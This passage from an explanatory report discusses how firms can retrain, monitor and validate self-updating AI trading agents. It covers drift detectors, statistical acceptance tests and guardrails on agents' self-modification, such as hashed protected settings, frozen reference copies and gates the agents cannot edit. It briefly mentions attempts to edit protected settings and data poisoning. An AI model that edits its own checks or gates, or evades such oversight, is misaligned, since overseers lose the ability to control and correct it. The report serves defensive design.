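Ma and Wu (2026), in *Guardrailed Meta-Agent Loops*, tested a stricter design in which the system can choose changes only from a fixed list. People set its goals, budget, evaluation data and conditions for release. The software stores a hash of these settings, a short code that changes if anybody edits them, and checks it before every stage. The planner can pick an item from the list, but ordinary code decides what that item does:

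new settings = clip(old settings + the change assigned to that item)

Clipping keeps each of seven numerical settings within a permitted range, which limits how far the system can change however many rounds it runs. The planner can pick at most two items per round, plus one while the system is idle, and this limits how fast the system can change.

The list might let the example agent lengthen or shorten its trend window by five days at a time, within a range of 40 to 90 days. The agent could then never reach a 20-day window by a series of small steps. The firm could also test the whole range in advance, which is impossible for billions of freely changing weights.

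Ma and Wu ran the system in a simulation of a robot learning to fold shirts. When it could pick changes between rounds, it reached a 95% success rate in all 50 runs and used an average of 103 simulated hours of computing. Without those changes, it never reached the target within its budget of 160 hours. Changes made while the system was idle had no effect. The system also rejected all 176 outputs designed to break its rules, such as attempts to edit protected settings.

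The improvement shows that tight limits can leave room for useful learning, but Ma and Wu had adjusted the simulator so that the permitted changes could reach the target. Their planner followed a fixed table of rules and was not a language model. They also never ran the system without its safeguards, so the experiment cannot show how much harm the safeguards prevented or how much they limited the improvement. Someone with enough access could also rewrite the entire record and calculate new hashes, so a firm should keep a separate copy where the agent's operators cannot change it.

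Ma and Wu's most useful result for a trading firm may be about recovery from system crashes. They interrupted the system at 240 points, and it always recovered the correct final result, but in 30 cases it had called the planner twice. This was harmless because their planner always gave the same answer. A language model might choose a different change the second time, and a trading system that repeats a step might send the same order twice. The firm can prevent this by giving every update and order a unique number and rejecting any number that has already appeared.

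## What should trigger retraining

The example agent adjusts itself a little every evening, within its caps. Retraining is a bigger step because the firm refits the model on a new data set, and the new model may behave differently throughout. A firm can retrain on a fixed date, after a change in the market data, after a fall in performance, or ahead of a known event such as a new market rule.

| Trigger | What the firm measures | How soon it reacts | What it misses |
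|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar | Time since the last retraining | Half the interval after a change, on average | Whether retraining is needed at all |
| Input data | Difference between recent data and the data at validation | Days to weeks | Changes in what the data predicts |
| Performance | Profit, forecast errors, trading costs | Days to years, depending on the noise | Dangers that have not yet cost money |
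| Known event | Announced changes to rules, fees, contracts or vendors | Before the change | Anything nobody announced |

### Fixed dates and known events

Calendar triggers need no statistics, and researchers have chosen different intervals. The portfolio model in *Smart Predict--then--Optimize Paradigm for Portfolio Optimization in Real Markets* (2026) is retrained from scratch every month. The trading agents in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Automated Stock Trading* (2025) are retrained every three months. The models in *Online Ensemble Learning for Sector Rotation* (2023) are retrained only once a year to save computing costs.

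If a firm retrains every quarter, or 63 trading days, the next retraining date comes about 32 trading days after a market change, on average. Training and testing add to that delay. Dasari (2026), in *When to Retrain*, compared several triggers in 3,933 simulated runs and found that this added time can disrupt a schedule. In one setting, retraining was scheduled every 500 steps but took 520, so the system skipped every other date because the previous retraining was still running. A firm that schedules retraining monthly but needs five weeks to train and test would have the same problem.

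Known events give the firm more warning. An exchange may announce new fees or trading hours, a regulator may publish a new rule, or a vendor may replace the language model the agent runs on. These events can make old data misleading even if prices look much the same. Danielsson and Uthemann (2023), in *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations*, apply the economist Robert Lucas's argument that people change how they make decisions when the rules change. A pattern the agent learned under the old rule may therefore no longer hold under the new one.

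It makes sense to stop the agent's updates and reduce its positions on the day the rules change, then retrain it after enough new data has arrived. Retraining the night before would not help, because all the available data would still come from the old rules.

### Changes in the input data

Banks often use the population stability index (PSI) to check whether current loan applicants still resemble those on whom they built a credit model. A trading firm can use it to measure data drift. It sorts an input into groups and compares the share of observations in each group now (P) with the share at validation (q):

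PSI = sum over all groups of (P − q) × ln(P / q)

Suppose 50% of days in the validation data were calm, 30% normal and 20% turbulent, and the recent shares are 35%, 30% and 35%. (These numbers are illustrative, as are those in the later examples.) The index is then:

(−0.15) × ln(0.70) + 0 + 0.15 × ln(1.75) ≈ 0.14

PSI is the sum of two KL divergences, one in each direction (*Metric Hub*, 2026). By convention, a value below 0.1 means no substantial change and a value of 0.25 or more means a substantial one. In *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*, du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023) trace these thresholds to a proposal by Lewis and describe them as rules of thumb that are hard to justify statistically. *Metric Hub* uses 0.2 as the upper threshold instead.

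The main problem is that chance alone produces larger PSI values when the sample is small or the data are split into more groups. If nothing has changed and the observations are independent, PSI times the sample size roughly follows a chi-square distribution, with one degree of freedom fewer than the number of groups. Under those conditions, with 60 days of data in ten equal groups, PSI averages about 0.15, exceeds 0.1 about three quarters of the time and exceeds 0.25 about one time in eleven. With 10,000 observations, only one unchanged sample in twenty would exceed 0.0017, so a value just under 0.1 would be overwhelming evidence of a change.

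A firm can set a better threshold by simulation, as du Pisanie and colleagues describe. It draws thousands of samples of the same size from the validation data, calculates the PSI for each, and sets the threshold at the PSI that only 5% of the samples exceed. Turbulent days tend to cluster, so the firm should draw blocks of consecutive days instead of single days.

For the three groups above and a 60-day window, the 5% threshold is about 0.1 if days are independent. If every new day were turbulent, PSI would pass 0.1 after 11 trading days and 0.25 after 18. PSI becomes infinite if a group is empty in one of the samples, so the firm also needs a rule for conditions that never appeared at validation.

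A real change in the inputs may be harmless. In an example from du Pisanie and colleagues, the share of men among 100,000 bank customers rises from 50% to 50.5%. The change is statistically significant on a standard test, with a p-value of 0.15%, but it would matter to few bankers. In Dasari's study of fraud detection on 590,000 payment transactions, 190 of 428 input variables had clearly shifted, but the model's performance had not consistently worsened.

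PSI also misses some changes. It looks at one input at a time, so it doesn't detect a change in how inputs move together, such as shares and bonds starting to fall on the same days. It also doesn't detect a change in what the inputs predict, which researchers call concept drift. If a rising price used to predict further rises and no longer does, the agent's inputs may look the same as before.

### How long a fall in profit takes to show

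CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, is a standard method for detecting a lasting fall in an average. It adds up the daily shortfall against a reference level and goes back to zero whenever the total would turn negative. The example agent earns $40,000 on an average day at a Sharpe ratio of 1, and nothing at a Sharpe ratio of 0. The reference level is halfway between them:

S_new = max(0, S_old + $20,000 − today's profit)

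The alarm goes off when S exceeds a chosen level, H. While the strategy works, S tends to fall by $20,000 a day and stays fairly low. After the strategy fails, S tends to rise by the same amount each day, but the daily noise is $630,000, more than thirty times as large.

The firm chooses H by deciding how many false alarms it can tolerate. A continuous-time approximation, which assumes independent and normally distributed results, gives two formulas:

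average time between false alarms = (2 / Δ²) × (e^b − b − 1)

average delay after a real change = (2 / Δ²) × (e^(−b) + b − 1)

Δ is the size of the change in daily standard deviations. Here it is 1 / √252, or 0.063, which makes 2 / Δ² equal to 504. b is Δ × H divided by the daily standard deviation, which for this agent is simply H in units of $10 million. Allowing one false alarm in about five years, or 1,260 trading days, gives:

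e^b − b − 1 = 1,260 / 504 = 2.5, so b ≈ 1.636 and H ≈ $16.4 million

average delay = 504 × (0.195 + 1.636 − 1) ≈ 420 trading days

During those 20 months, the agent takes its full risk and misses out on about $17 million of expected profit. An alarm that went off at random an average of once every 1,260 days would have an average delay of 1,260 days, so checking profits daily is only three times as fast as using a random alarm.

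The firm can shorten the delay by accepting more false alarms:

| One false alarm every | Alarm level, H | Average delay (trading days) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | $8.6 million | 142 |
| 5 years | $16.4 million | 420 |
| 10 years | $20.9 million | 612 |

The calculation assumes that S is at zero when the strategy fails, so the delay is somewhat shorter if S has already risen by chance. But it also assumes a sudden and complete failure. If the Sharpe ratio fell only to 0.5, S would have no upward trend, and with H at $16.4 million the alarm would take about 675 days on average.

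Profit alone is therefore too slow a trigger, but it is still worth monitoring because it can reveal a failing strategy when nothing else has changed.

### Faster signals

The delay depends mainly on how large the change is compared with the signal's daily noise. With one false alarm in five years, the same formulas give:

| Change, in daily standard deviations | Average delay (trading days) |
|---|---|
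| 0.063 (profit, when the Sharpe ratio falls from 1 to 0) | 420 |
| 0.25 | 90 |
| 0.5 | 33 |
| 1 | 11 |

Suppose the agent sends an average of 200 orders a day, with a standard deviation of 40. If the average rises to 240, CUSUM detects the increase in about 11 trading days. Now suppose its trading costs average $10,000 a day, with a standard deviation of $8,000. If that average rises to $14,000, CUSUM takes about 33 days to detect the increase from daily costs. In daily profit, the extra $4,000 is less than 1% of a standard deviation, so the alarm would come hardly sooner than a false alarm would if costs had not changed.

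Forecast error is a fast signal only if the forecasts were good to begin with. An agent that trades one contract can reach a Sharpe ratio of 1 with forecasts whose correlation with the next day's return is only 0.063. If those forecasts become worthless, their average squared error rises by about 0.8%, but the daily squared error has a standard deviation of about 140% of its average. Forecast error is then a much weaker signal than profit. Errors in volatility forecasts are more useful because volatility is easier to predict. If volatility doubles, the average squared return is four times its forecast, and a monitor should detect the change within about two weeks.

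Not all of these signals should trigger retraining. If the order rate changes while the market data looks normal, the cause is probably policy drift, and the firm should restore the validated version. Using several monitors also increases the number of false alarms. Four independent monitors that each raise one false alarm every five years will together raise one about every 15 months.

### ADWIN, and how updates can hide a change

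CUSUM works best when the firm knows roughly how large a change to expect. ADWIN, short for adaptive windowing, avoids this requirement. Bifet and Gavaldà published it in 2007. It keeps a window of recent values on a scale from 0 to 1 and tries different ways of splitting the window into an older and a newer part. If the two averages differ by more than a limit ε, it signals a change and drops the oldest data. In its simplest form, the limit is:

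ε = √( ln(4n / p) / (2m) ), where 1/m = 1/n_old + 1/n_new

Here n is the number of values in the window, n_old and n_new are the numbers in its older and newer parts, and p sets the tolerance for false alarms. More data makes ε smaller, so ADWIN can detect large changes quickly but takes longer to detect small ones.

Suppose the firm records whether each order cost more than predicted, and the share that did rises from 20% to 40%. With p at 0.002, which Dasari used, and 5,000 orders in the window, ADWIN needs about 210 orders after the change to detect it, or just over four days at 50 orders a day. If the firm instead records whether each day made a loss, the failing strategy raises the share of losing days only from 47.5% to 50%, and ADWIN would need about 118 years of data on each side of the change.

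This caution shows up in tests. *AdaptLSTM* (2026) compared detectors on forecasts of cloud-computing workloads. ADWIN never raised an alarm in any of the four scenarios, and Page–Hinkley, a relative of CUSUM, raised one. Updating the model every eight steps, without any detector, worked much better. But the paper proposes a rival detector, and its test streams were short. Dasari found the opposite problem on the fraud data, where ADWIN used its entire retraining allowance on false alarms in 51 of 54 settings because fraud is rare and the errors were so uneven.

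In Dasari's tests, models that adjusted after every observation kept their error rate so steady that ADWIN triggered only about one retraining per run, even when the simulation had changed the relation between inputs and outcomes. This is Dasari's most important result for a self-updating agent, because a firm that monitors only the live agent could miss such changes too.

The firm can avoid this by running a frozen copy of the validated version on the same data, without letting it trade. If the frozen copy's forecasts get worse, the market has changed. If its forecasts stay good while the live agent's get worse, the updates are probably at fault.

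### Diagnosis before retraining

An alarm shows that something has changed, but retraining is the right response to only some causes. The firm should first freeze the agent's updates and let it keep trading, using the validated version if there is any doubt about recent updates. The firm may also reduce positions. Halts after large losses are a separate control with their own limits.

Because a freeze does little harm, the firm can accept some false alarms in order to detect problems sooner. It can set a sensitive alarm for freezes and investigations, perhaps with one false alarm a year, and require stronger evidence before it retrains.

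The first thing to check is the data. When a futures contract expires, the next one may trade at a different price, and a vendor that joins the two series without an adjustment creates a false price jump. Retraining would teach the agent to trade on this error. A second data source will usually reveal the error within minutes.

A temporary shock is harder to recognise. If the agent retrains on two weeks of extreme volatility, the market may be calm again by the time the new version has passed its tests. Fujiwara, Matsubara and Sakurai (2026) note in *When to Retrain after Drift* that retraining too early fits the model to passing noise, while waiting too long leaves an outdated version in use.

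One proposed test checks whether enough data has arrived since the alarm to retrain. It predicts each new observation from similar earlier ones, and passes if there are enough close matches and the errors shrink as it relies more on the closest ones. On four data sets, including motion capture and automobile data, the method did at least as well as the best fixed waiting period.

The method assumes that similar situations lead to similar next steps, which is reasonable for a machine but not for daily market returns. It might help a firm decide when to re-estimate volatility, but not when to re-estimate average profit, because estimating the agent's average daily profit with even a $20,000 standard error takes nearly 1,000 trading days.

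The agent's own trades may also have affected the data, as with the hypothetical bond-trading agent that treated its effect on prices as a signal. If prices seem to rise every afternoon, for instance, the firm can check whether they also rise on afternoons when the agent did not trade. It can also withhold the agent's orders on a few randomly chosen days for comparison.

Finally, someone may be poisoning the data by feeding the agent false examples so that it learns a harmful rule. A rival could place misleading orders after small price falls until the agent learns to sell at those moments, then buy from it cheaply. Retraining automatically after every alarm makes this easier, because the attacker can choose when the agent learns by triggering an alarm.

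The choice of training data determines how much influence the attacker gets. Three poisoned days are 5% of a 60-day data set but only about 0.2% of a five-year one. With a daily decay factor of 0.94, the latest three days carry 17% of the weight. The firm can train one candidate with the suspicious days and one without, then compare their positions on the test markets. If the positions differ substantially, a person should examine those days before the agent learns from them.

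### Learning from rare crises

Crises set off every kind of alarm, but they are so rare that they give an agent little data to learn from. Danielsson and Uthemann cite a database in which the typical OECD country has a systemic financial crisis in one year out of 43. If years were independent, 20 years of data from one country would have about a 62% chance of containing no crisis year.

Because crises are rare, a crisis detector is also unreliable. Even if it flagged 95% of crisis years and wrongly flagged only 5% of ordinary ones, about seven in ten of its alarms would be false.

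More historical data is of limited help because crises differ from each other. According to Danielsson and Uthemann, they share the same basic causes: high borrowing, a rush to safe assets, and mistrust in an opaque system. But the details change. In 2008, for example, the crucial channel was banks' practice of packaging risky mortgages and keeping parts of the packages, and people understood only afterwards which data mattered.

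They also distinguish exogenous risk, which statisticians can estimate from past prices, from endogenous risk, which comes from how market participants react to each other. Endogenous risk becomes fully visible only under extreme stress. After a crisis, new rules and rescue policies change those reactions again, so even an agent that has learned the last crash well may be wrong about the next one.

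Danielsson and Uthemann write mainly about AI that advises financial authorities, which have to act in a crisis. A trading firm can usually take less risk instead. During a crisis, it should therefore freeze updates and rely on its fixed rule for shrinking positions. It can add the new data to its store of past crises later.

### Whether retraining repays its cost

Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, treat retraining as a choice between two costs:

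total cost = number of retrainings × cost of each + cost of the model's errors

The first term includes computing, staff time and tests. Their paper builds on earlier work such as *Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models* (2023), which compared the cost of keeping an outdated model with the cost of replacing it.

Regol and colleagues also derive an upper limit on how often retraining can be worthwhile. Let c be the cost of one retraining and L the most that one extra period of data can change the model's results in any later period. Over T periods, the best number of retrainings is at most:

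T − √(c / L)

Suppose one retraining costs $500,000, and the agent's average daily profit falls by $160 for every trading day since its last retraining. After a month without retraining, the agent earns about $70,000 a month less. Over 12 months, the limit is 12 − √(500,000 / 70,000) ≈ 9.3, or nine retrainings.

Under the same assumption, a tighter rule of thumb is that one retraining saves at most L × the months since the previous one × the months until the next. A monthly retraining saves at most $70,000, and a quarterly one at most 3 × 3 × $70,000 = $630,000. Quarterly retraining could repay its cost only if it fully restored the lost profit, which is unlikely with such noisy data. If it restored half, regular retrainings would need to be at least about four months apart to cover their cost.

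To decide when to retrain, Regol and colleagues fit a simple model that forecasts the accuracy of the current model and possible future ones. Their method retrains only if doing so lowers a cautious estimate of total cost, set so that the actual cost should stay below it 95% of the time. It had the lowest combined cost on six of seven data sets and the second lowest on the other.

None of the seven involved trading. The closest was predicting whether electricity prices in New South Wales would rise or fall. The new method retrained an average of 0.1 times per run when the retraining cost was high and 2.5 times when it was low, reaching 75% accuracy in the low-cost case. ADWIN, which doesn't factor in cost, retrained about once in both cases and reached 70%. A schedule chosen with perfect knowledge of the future would have retrained 5.6 times in the low-cost case and reached 83%, so the new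 method still retrained too rarely.

The direct evidence from financial markets is mixed. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Equity Trading* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) trained five standard reinforcement-learning algorithms to trade 20 large US shares, then tested them on data from 2019 and 2020 with and without regular retraining. *FinSMART* (2026) took a language model that trades on news, retrained it every six months, and tested it from January 2019 to June 2021.

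| System | Sharpe ratio, trained once | Sharpe ratio, retrained |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and Zhang: A2C | 0.82 | 0.99 |
| Wang and Zhang: PPO | 1.09 | 1.30 |
| Wang and Zhang: SAC | 1.33 | 1.28 |
| Wang and Zhang: TD3 | 1.37 | 1.27 |
| Wang and Zhang: DDPG | 1.38 | 1.09 |
| *FinSMART* | 1.97 | 2.41 |

Retraining helped the two weakest agents in Wang and Zhang's test and hurt the other three. The DDPG agent's annual return fell from 55.5% to 29.8%. Wang and Zhang suggest that DDPG is hard to tune for every retraining window, so the version trained once may have been tuned more carefully than the retrained ones. Automatic retraining could easily have the same problem. The evidence is thin, because they did not report how much results varied between training runs and chose only companies that survived from 2000 to 2020.

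*FinSMART* reports a larger improvement, but its return formulas omit trading costs even though the system replaces its positions daily. Costs would lower both Sharpe ratios, so the gain from retraining is more believable than either ratio.

The choice of training data may matter as much as the timing of retraining. *The Nonstationarity-Complexity Tradeoff in Return Prediction* (Capponi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that chooses the length of the data window and the complexity of the model together. In tests on 17 US industry portfolios from 1990 to 2016, the method explained 14% more of the variation in returns than the best fixed window and raised the monthly Sharpe ratio from 0.30 to 0.33.

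The best fixed window differed between recessions. In 1990, medium and long windows did worse than a forecast of zero, while the shortest had a small positive result. In 2001 and 2008, a long window did almost as well as the adaptive method. A firm that always responded to an alarm by training only on recent data would have done well in 1990 but discarded useful history in 2001 and 2008.

### The case for frequent scheduled retraining

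The best argument for retraining on a frequent schedule is that it does not depend on detecting a problem. On average, CUSUM takes 420 trading days to detect a problem in a signal as noisy as profit, while a quarterly schedule triggers retraining about 32 trading days after the problem starts. A schedule also handles gradual changes, which detectors often miss, and is easy to plan and audit.

Dasari's experiments support this for models that stay fixed between retrainings. On simulated data with a gradual change, scheduled retraining reached 71.2% accuracy after the change, compared with 61.4% for a trigger based on the error rate and 55.2% for ADWIN. When the change was abrupt and retraining was quick, the error-rate trigger used up an average of 11.7 retrainings on noise before the change and had none left after it. On loan data from LendingClub, a US lender, scheduled retraining reached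 70.4%, compared with 69.2% for ADWIN, 66.7% for the error-rate trigger and 48.9% for no retraining.

This argument is much weaker for an agent that already updates itself. When Dasari let the models learn from every observation, no retraining trigger meaningfully outperformed never retraining in any of 54 comparisons. On the loan data, never retraining reached 71.5% and the schedule 70.2%. Dasari used simple linear models that learned the correct answer immediately, so the result may not carry over to a neural network that learns from noisy profits within tight caps. It does suggest that a firm should ask what retraining adds to the nightly updates before paying for it.

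Other studies find limited benefits from frequent retraining. In *ML-Based Bidding Price Prediction for Pay-As-Bid Ancillary Services Markets* (2025), weekly or monthly retraining barely changed the revenue from bidding in Germany's reserve-power auctions, though the test covered a short period. *Analyzing the retraining frequency of global forecasting models* (2025) found that models trained on many series at once often kept their accuracy with less frequent retraining and produced steadier forecasts. *Prepared for the Unknown* (2025) had more success with a drift detector than Dasari did. On computing-capacity data, the detector reduced retraining with little loss of accuracy, although a schedule worked better for some series.

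For the example agent, a firm could reasonably train a candidate version every quarter, on a date outsiders cannot predict, and use it only if it passes the firm's acceptance tests and does better than the current version. Most quarters might end with no replacement. Between those dates, alarms from the data, costs, order rate and frozen copy would trigger a freeze and a diagnosis, followed by early retraining if the change looks real and lasting. Dasari suggests combining schedules with alarms but did not test this, so a firm should record what caused each alarm and adjust its thresholds accordingly.

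## What an updated version must pass before it trades

Suppose the example agent's quarterly retraining has produced a candidate to replace the current version. The candidate would have earned more than the current version on its training data, but so would almost any candidate, because training selects for higher earnings on that data. The firm still has to find out whether the candidate is safe and whether it really trades better. A few months of tests can reveal a lot about its safety but surprisingly little about whether it trades better.

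### From candidate to full limits

A cautious firm exposes the candidate to the real market gradually. (The lengths and sizes are illustrative, as are the other numbers for the example agent.)

| Stage | Length | Faults it can catch |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen copy | Minutes | A mix-up between the version tested and the version deployed |
| Unseen data | Hours | Patterns that existed only in the training data |
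| Stress and multi-agent tests | Days | Dangerous positions in a crisis, harmful reactions to other traders |
| Running without orders | 20 trading days | Faulty data feeds, late or malformed orders |
| Trading at 10% of usual size | 60 trading days | Poor prices and unexpected costs |
| Full limits | Until the next version | Price impact that appears only at full size |

The firm first switches off the candidate's updates and saves a complete copy, including its weights, memory, prompts, code and running averages. It records a hash of the copy and checks the hash at every later stage. Otherwise, the candidate could keep learning during its tests, and the firm would approve a version that had since changed.

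The next test uses data the candidate has never trained on, usually the most recent. The same data can't be reused after a failure, because developers who adjust the candidate and retest it on that data are fitting it to the test. The test also has to be realistic. Of the 80 trading-agent studies that Xia and colleagues examined closely, only 48 report a control for survivorship bias, which arises when a test leaves out companies that failed, and only 47 explain how they assume orders execute.

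The stress tests run the candidate through the fixed set of crisis markets, and the multi-agent tests repeat the checks for retaliation and crowded selling. These tests use a frozen candidate, but its daily updates will resume and it will have changed a month later, so the firm should also test the updater. The firm can start the candidate at a hundred points in past and invented data, let it update every day for 60 days, and check all the resulting versions against its limits.

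In the fourth stage, often called shadow running, the candidate receives live data alongside the current version and records the orders it would send, without sending them. Given the same data, it should choose the same positions as in the test environment. If it doesn't, one of the two systems is misreading the data. Its simulated profit means little, because over 20 days a good version of the example agent earns $800,000 on average, with a standard deviation of $2.8 million. Shadow running also cannot show how the market would react to the orders.

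Trading at a tenth of the usual size begins to show this, but profit is a poor guide. A version with a true Sharpe ratio of 1 loses money over 60 days about 31% of the time. Costs are easier to judge. If they average $1,000 a day at this size with a standard deviation of $800, a 40% increase is about four standard errors after 60 days. But a small trial understates price impact. If each contract moves the price by the same amount, the impact per contract at a tenth of the size is a tenth of what it will be at full size. Increasing positions in several steps and measuring costs at each is safer.

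### Why restoring the old version does not undo trades

If the candidate misbehaves at any stage, the firm can restore the validated version within seconds, but this changes only future orders. In the earlier example with bond and oil futures, the two versions' target positions differed by $25 million, so restoring the validated version means trading that amount. This costs $25,000 if trading costs are 0.1%, and $250,000 in a disorderly market where they might reach 1%, on top of whatever the candidate has already lost. A kill function cannot prevent these costs, because the candidate's orders have already executed.

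Wei, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agent Harness*, make the same point about agents that revise their own prompts, memory and tools: restoring a robot's software changes its next commands but does not repair an injury the robot has caused. They also say that recovery has to cover learned skills, stored memory and temporary files as well as code. If a trading agent's memory is not restored, a note written by the withdrawn version could influence the restored one. The withdrawn version's trades also remain in the training data, so the firm has to decide whether to train later versions on them.

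During the trial, the firm can prepare for a return to the validated version. Each evening, it can calculate which trades the switch would require and roughly what they would cost. If the market could not absorb those trades in a day or two, the candidate has moved too far to be reversible in practice. The firm should also rehearse the switch, since an old version may fail if a data vendor has changed its format since it last ran.

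### How luck picks the winner

Developers usually build several candidates with different data windows, rewards and network sizes, then keep the best. The best result is partly luck, and the share of luck grows with the number of attempts.

The estimate of an annual Sharpe ratio has a standard error of about 1 / √years, so a strategy with no skill gets a result between −1 and +1 in about two one-year tests out of three. If the firm tests many such strategies and keeps the best, the average winning result is:

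| Independent candidates with no skill | Best Sharpe ratio, one-year test | Best Sharpe ratio, five-year test |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 0.7 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 1.4 |

If a firm backtests 100 worthless candidates, it should expect the best one to show a Sharpe ratio of 2.5, which would impress most investors. This is backtest overfitting, and it can happen even when every individual test is done correctly.

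David Bailey and Marcos López de Prado introduced a correction in 2014, the deflated Sharpe ratio. It is the probability that the winner's true Sharpe ratio is above zero, in the sense of a significance test, after allowing for the number of attempts:

DSR = Φ( (SR − SR₀) × √(T − 1) / √(1 − skew × SR + (kurtosis − 1) / 4 × SR²) )

SR is the winner's Sharpe ratio per day, T is the number of days, and Φ turns a number of standard errors into a probability. Skew is negative when large losses are more common than large gains, and kurtosis measures how often extreme days occur (3 for a normal distribution). SR₀ is the result to expect from luck:

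SR₀ = s × [0.423 × Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + 0.577 × Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(N × e))]

N is the number of independent candidates, s is the standard deviation of their Sharpe ratios, and e is about 2.718. For 100 candidates, the expression in square brackets equals 2.53.

Suppose the best of 100 candidates has an annual Sharpe ratio of 2 over three years, and returns are normal. With s at 1 / √3, the best candidate's expected Sharpe ratio from luck alone is 1.46, and the deflated Sharpe ratio is about 82%, below the usual 95% threshold. If the developers report only ten candidates, the same one scores 97% and passes. The correction therefore depends on the firm recording every candidate, including those it discarded. N related candidates count as fewer than N independent ones, and estimating how many takes judgement. The adjustment for skew also does nothing if the test period contains no large loss.

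### Too little evidence for a daily update

Even with only one candidate, the evidence builds slowly. To distinguish a Sharpe ratio of 1 from zero at one-sided 95% confidence, the measured ratio must be at least 1.645 standard errors above zero. With normal returns, that takes:

(1.645 / 1)² ≈ 2.7 years

A measured ratio of exactly 1 becomes significant after 2.7 years. But a strategy whose true ratio is 1 will measure below 1 half the time, and so fail a test of that length. For an 80% chance of passing, the test has to last about 6.2 years.

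The example agent makes about 680 updates in 2.7 years. By the time its record is convincing, later updates have long since replaced the version that began it, so the record is evidence about the whole updating process, not the version now trading.

Comparing the old and new versions on the same days removes much of the noise, but a single daily update changes so little that any improvement is still hard to detect. If an update raises the Sharpe ratio by 0.01 and the two versions' daily returns have a correlation of 0.999, detecting the improvement would take about 54 years. For a quarterly candidate that raises the ratio from 1 to 1.3, with a correlation of 0.9, it would take about six years.

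If a firm tests every daily update for profit, most of the updates that pass will do so by luck. Even if none of a year's 252 updates has any value, about 13 will pass a test at the 5% level. It makes more sense to check each daily update for harm, using its costs, its positions in the crisis markets and its distance from the validated version. The firm can save tests of profit for the quarterly candidates and for the updating process as a whole, since it can run that process over many years of past data.

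### Accepting only proven improvements

Some methods require strong statistical evidence that a new policy is better before the agent may adopt it. High-confidence policy improvement, published by Philip Thomas, Georgios Theocharous and Mohammad Ghavamzadeh in 2015, splits the data in two, using one part to choose a new policy and the other to calculate a lower bound on that policy's performance. The agent switches only if the bound is above the old policy's performance.

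The old policy collected the data, so the method gives more weight to sequences of actions that the new policy would have been more likely to choose than the old one. These weights multiply from day to day, so long sequences become nearly useless as evidence. If the two policies differ by a KL divergence of 0.01 each day and choose normally distributed position sizes, a 20-day sequence keeps about two thirds of its value as evidence, and a 252-day sequence keeps less than 1%. A trader too small to move prices can avoid the weights by calculating what the new policy would have earned on the same days, but the 54-year problem then returns.

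Wei and colleagues give a rule that also allows for repeated attempts. It scores each task with a loss between 0 and 1, and accepts a candidate only if:

average change in loss + √(2 × ln(K × T / δ) / m) < 0

Here K is the number of candidates in each round, T the number of rounds, δ the accepted chance of any mistake, and m the number of new, independent tasks in each round. The tasks must be new because a candidate will look better than it is on old tasks if developers or the agent have adjusted it to them. Wei and colleagues point out that two published systems of this kind reuse their tasks and so lack the independence the rule assumes.

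A market produces only one new day of data per day. With one candidate a day for a year and δ at 5%, the square root is 4.1 when m is 1, but the loss can fall by at most 1, so no daily update could pass. Testing one candidate a quarter on 63 new days lowers the square root to 0.37, but the candidate would still have to reduce the loss by more than a third of the whole scale. The rule is a worst-case bound, and it works much better for software agents that can run thousands of tasks overnight.

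### The Two-Gate rule

An agent that can rewrite itself might also choose ever more complicated models. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, describe an agent that separates two classes of data with a curve and may add another bend whenever that improves the fit. Each bend looks like an improvement, but a curve with enough bends fits any data, including noise.

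The paper measures this flexibility by VC dimension, the largest number of examples that a family of models can label in every possible way. The rule "buy if the trend is above x", with x free to vary, has a VC dimension of 1 because it can give a single day either label, but it can't label the weaker of two days' trends "buy" and the stronger one "don't buy".

The Two-Gate rule accepts a change only if it passes both of these:

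validation error of new version ≤ validation error of old version − (2ε + τ)

new model belongs to a family, fixed in advance, with VC dimension at most K

The margin ε is the most by which any model's measured error is likely to differ from its true error. It counts twice because the old version may be better than it looks and the new one worse. τ is the smallest improvement worth having. Up to a constant, with n validation examples:

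ε ≈ √((K + ln(1/δ)) / n)

Under the theorem, with high probability, every accepted change lowers the true error by at least τ, and the final model is nearly as good as the best of its type. Since ε covers every model in the family at once, the firm can reuse the same validation data for every change instead of collecting new data each time, provided it fixed the family and the margins before looking at that data. The minimum improvement also limits the number of changes. If the first version is wrong on 48% of days, the best possible one on 45%, and τ is half a percentage point, the agent can make at most six changes.

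The theorem assumes that all the data are independent draws from one fixed distribution. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that changing markets, or data that the agent's own actions influence, would need different mathematics. The margins are also far too wide for trading. With K at 10, δ at 5%, five years of daily data and the unknown constant set to 1, ε is about 0.10, so a new version's daily error rate would have to be 20 percentage points lower than the old one's. Lowering that requirement to one point would take about 2,000 years of data.

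The capacity cap is the more practical half. If the agent can choose only among 11 trend windows between 40 and 90 days, the VC dimension cannot exceed 3, because 11 rules cannot produce all 16 ways of labelling four days. The cap has to cover every model the agent could turn into, because a large collection of simple models can fit noise even if each one is limited separately. Nobody has a useful figure for the cap for a neural network with billions of weights, and such networks often predict better than worst-case theory suggests. Wang and colleagues argue only that this performance is not guaranteed once a system can keep enlarging itself. They also stress that the guarantee the gates provide fails if the agent can change them.

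### A test of gates on agents' own edits

The best recent evidence on what such a gate would reject comes from outside trading. In *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), language-model agents working with office apps, computer terminals and simulated customers wrote new rules for themselves after failures. A separate program, which the agents could not edit, decided which rules to keep. Where possible, it replayed up to three earlier failures and up to two earlier successes with the new rule in force. A rule had to improve its target score by at least 0.05, on a scale from 0 to 1, without lowering any other replayed score by 0.05 or more.

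The agents proposed 2,306 rules in 16 runs, and the program rejected 1,062 of them, 383 because of replay results. In 211 of those 383 cases (55%), the rule had fixed the failure that prompted it but made something else worse. A simpler gate that checked only whether the original failure was fixed would have accepted all 211. Some of these replay results may be due to chance, since the agents behave differently from run to run and the program replayed each case only once per check. The program probably also missed some damage, since it had only two protected cases.

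The agents with the gate scored higher than unmodified agents in all 16 comparisons, but only two of the differences were distinguishable from zero. Tayebati and colleagues never ran the same agents with self-written rules and no gate, so the gate's contribution is unknown. The agents with the gate cost 1.72 times as much in total as the unmodified agents and took between 1.7 and 7 times as long to run.

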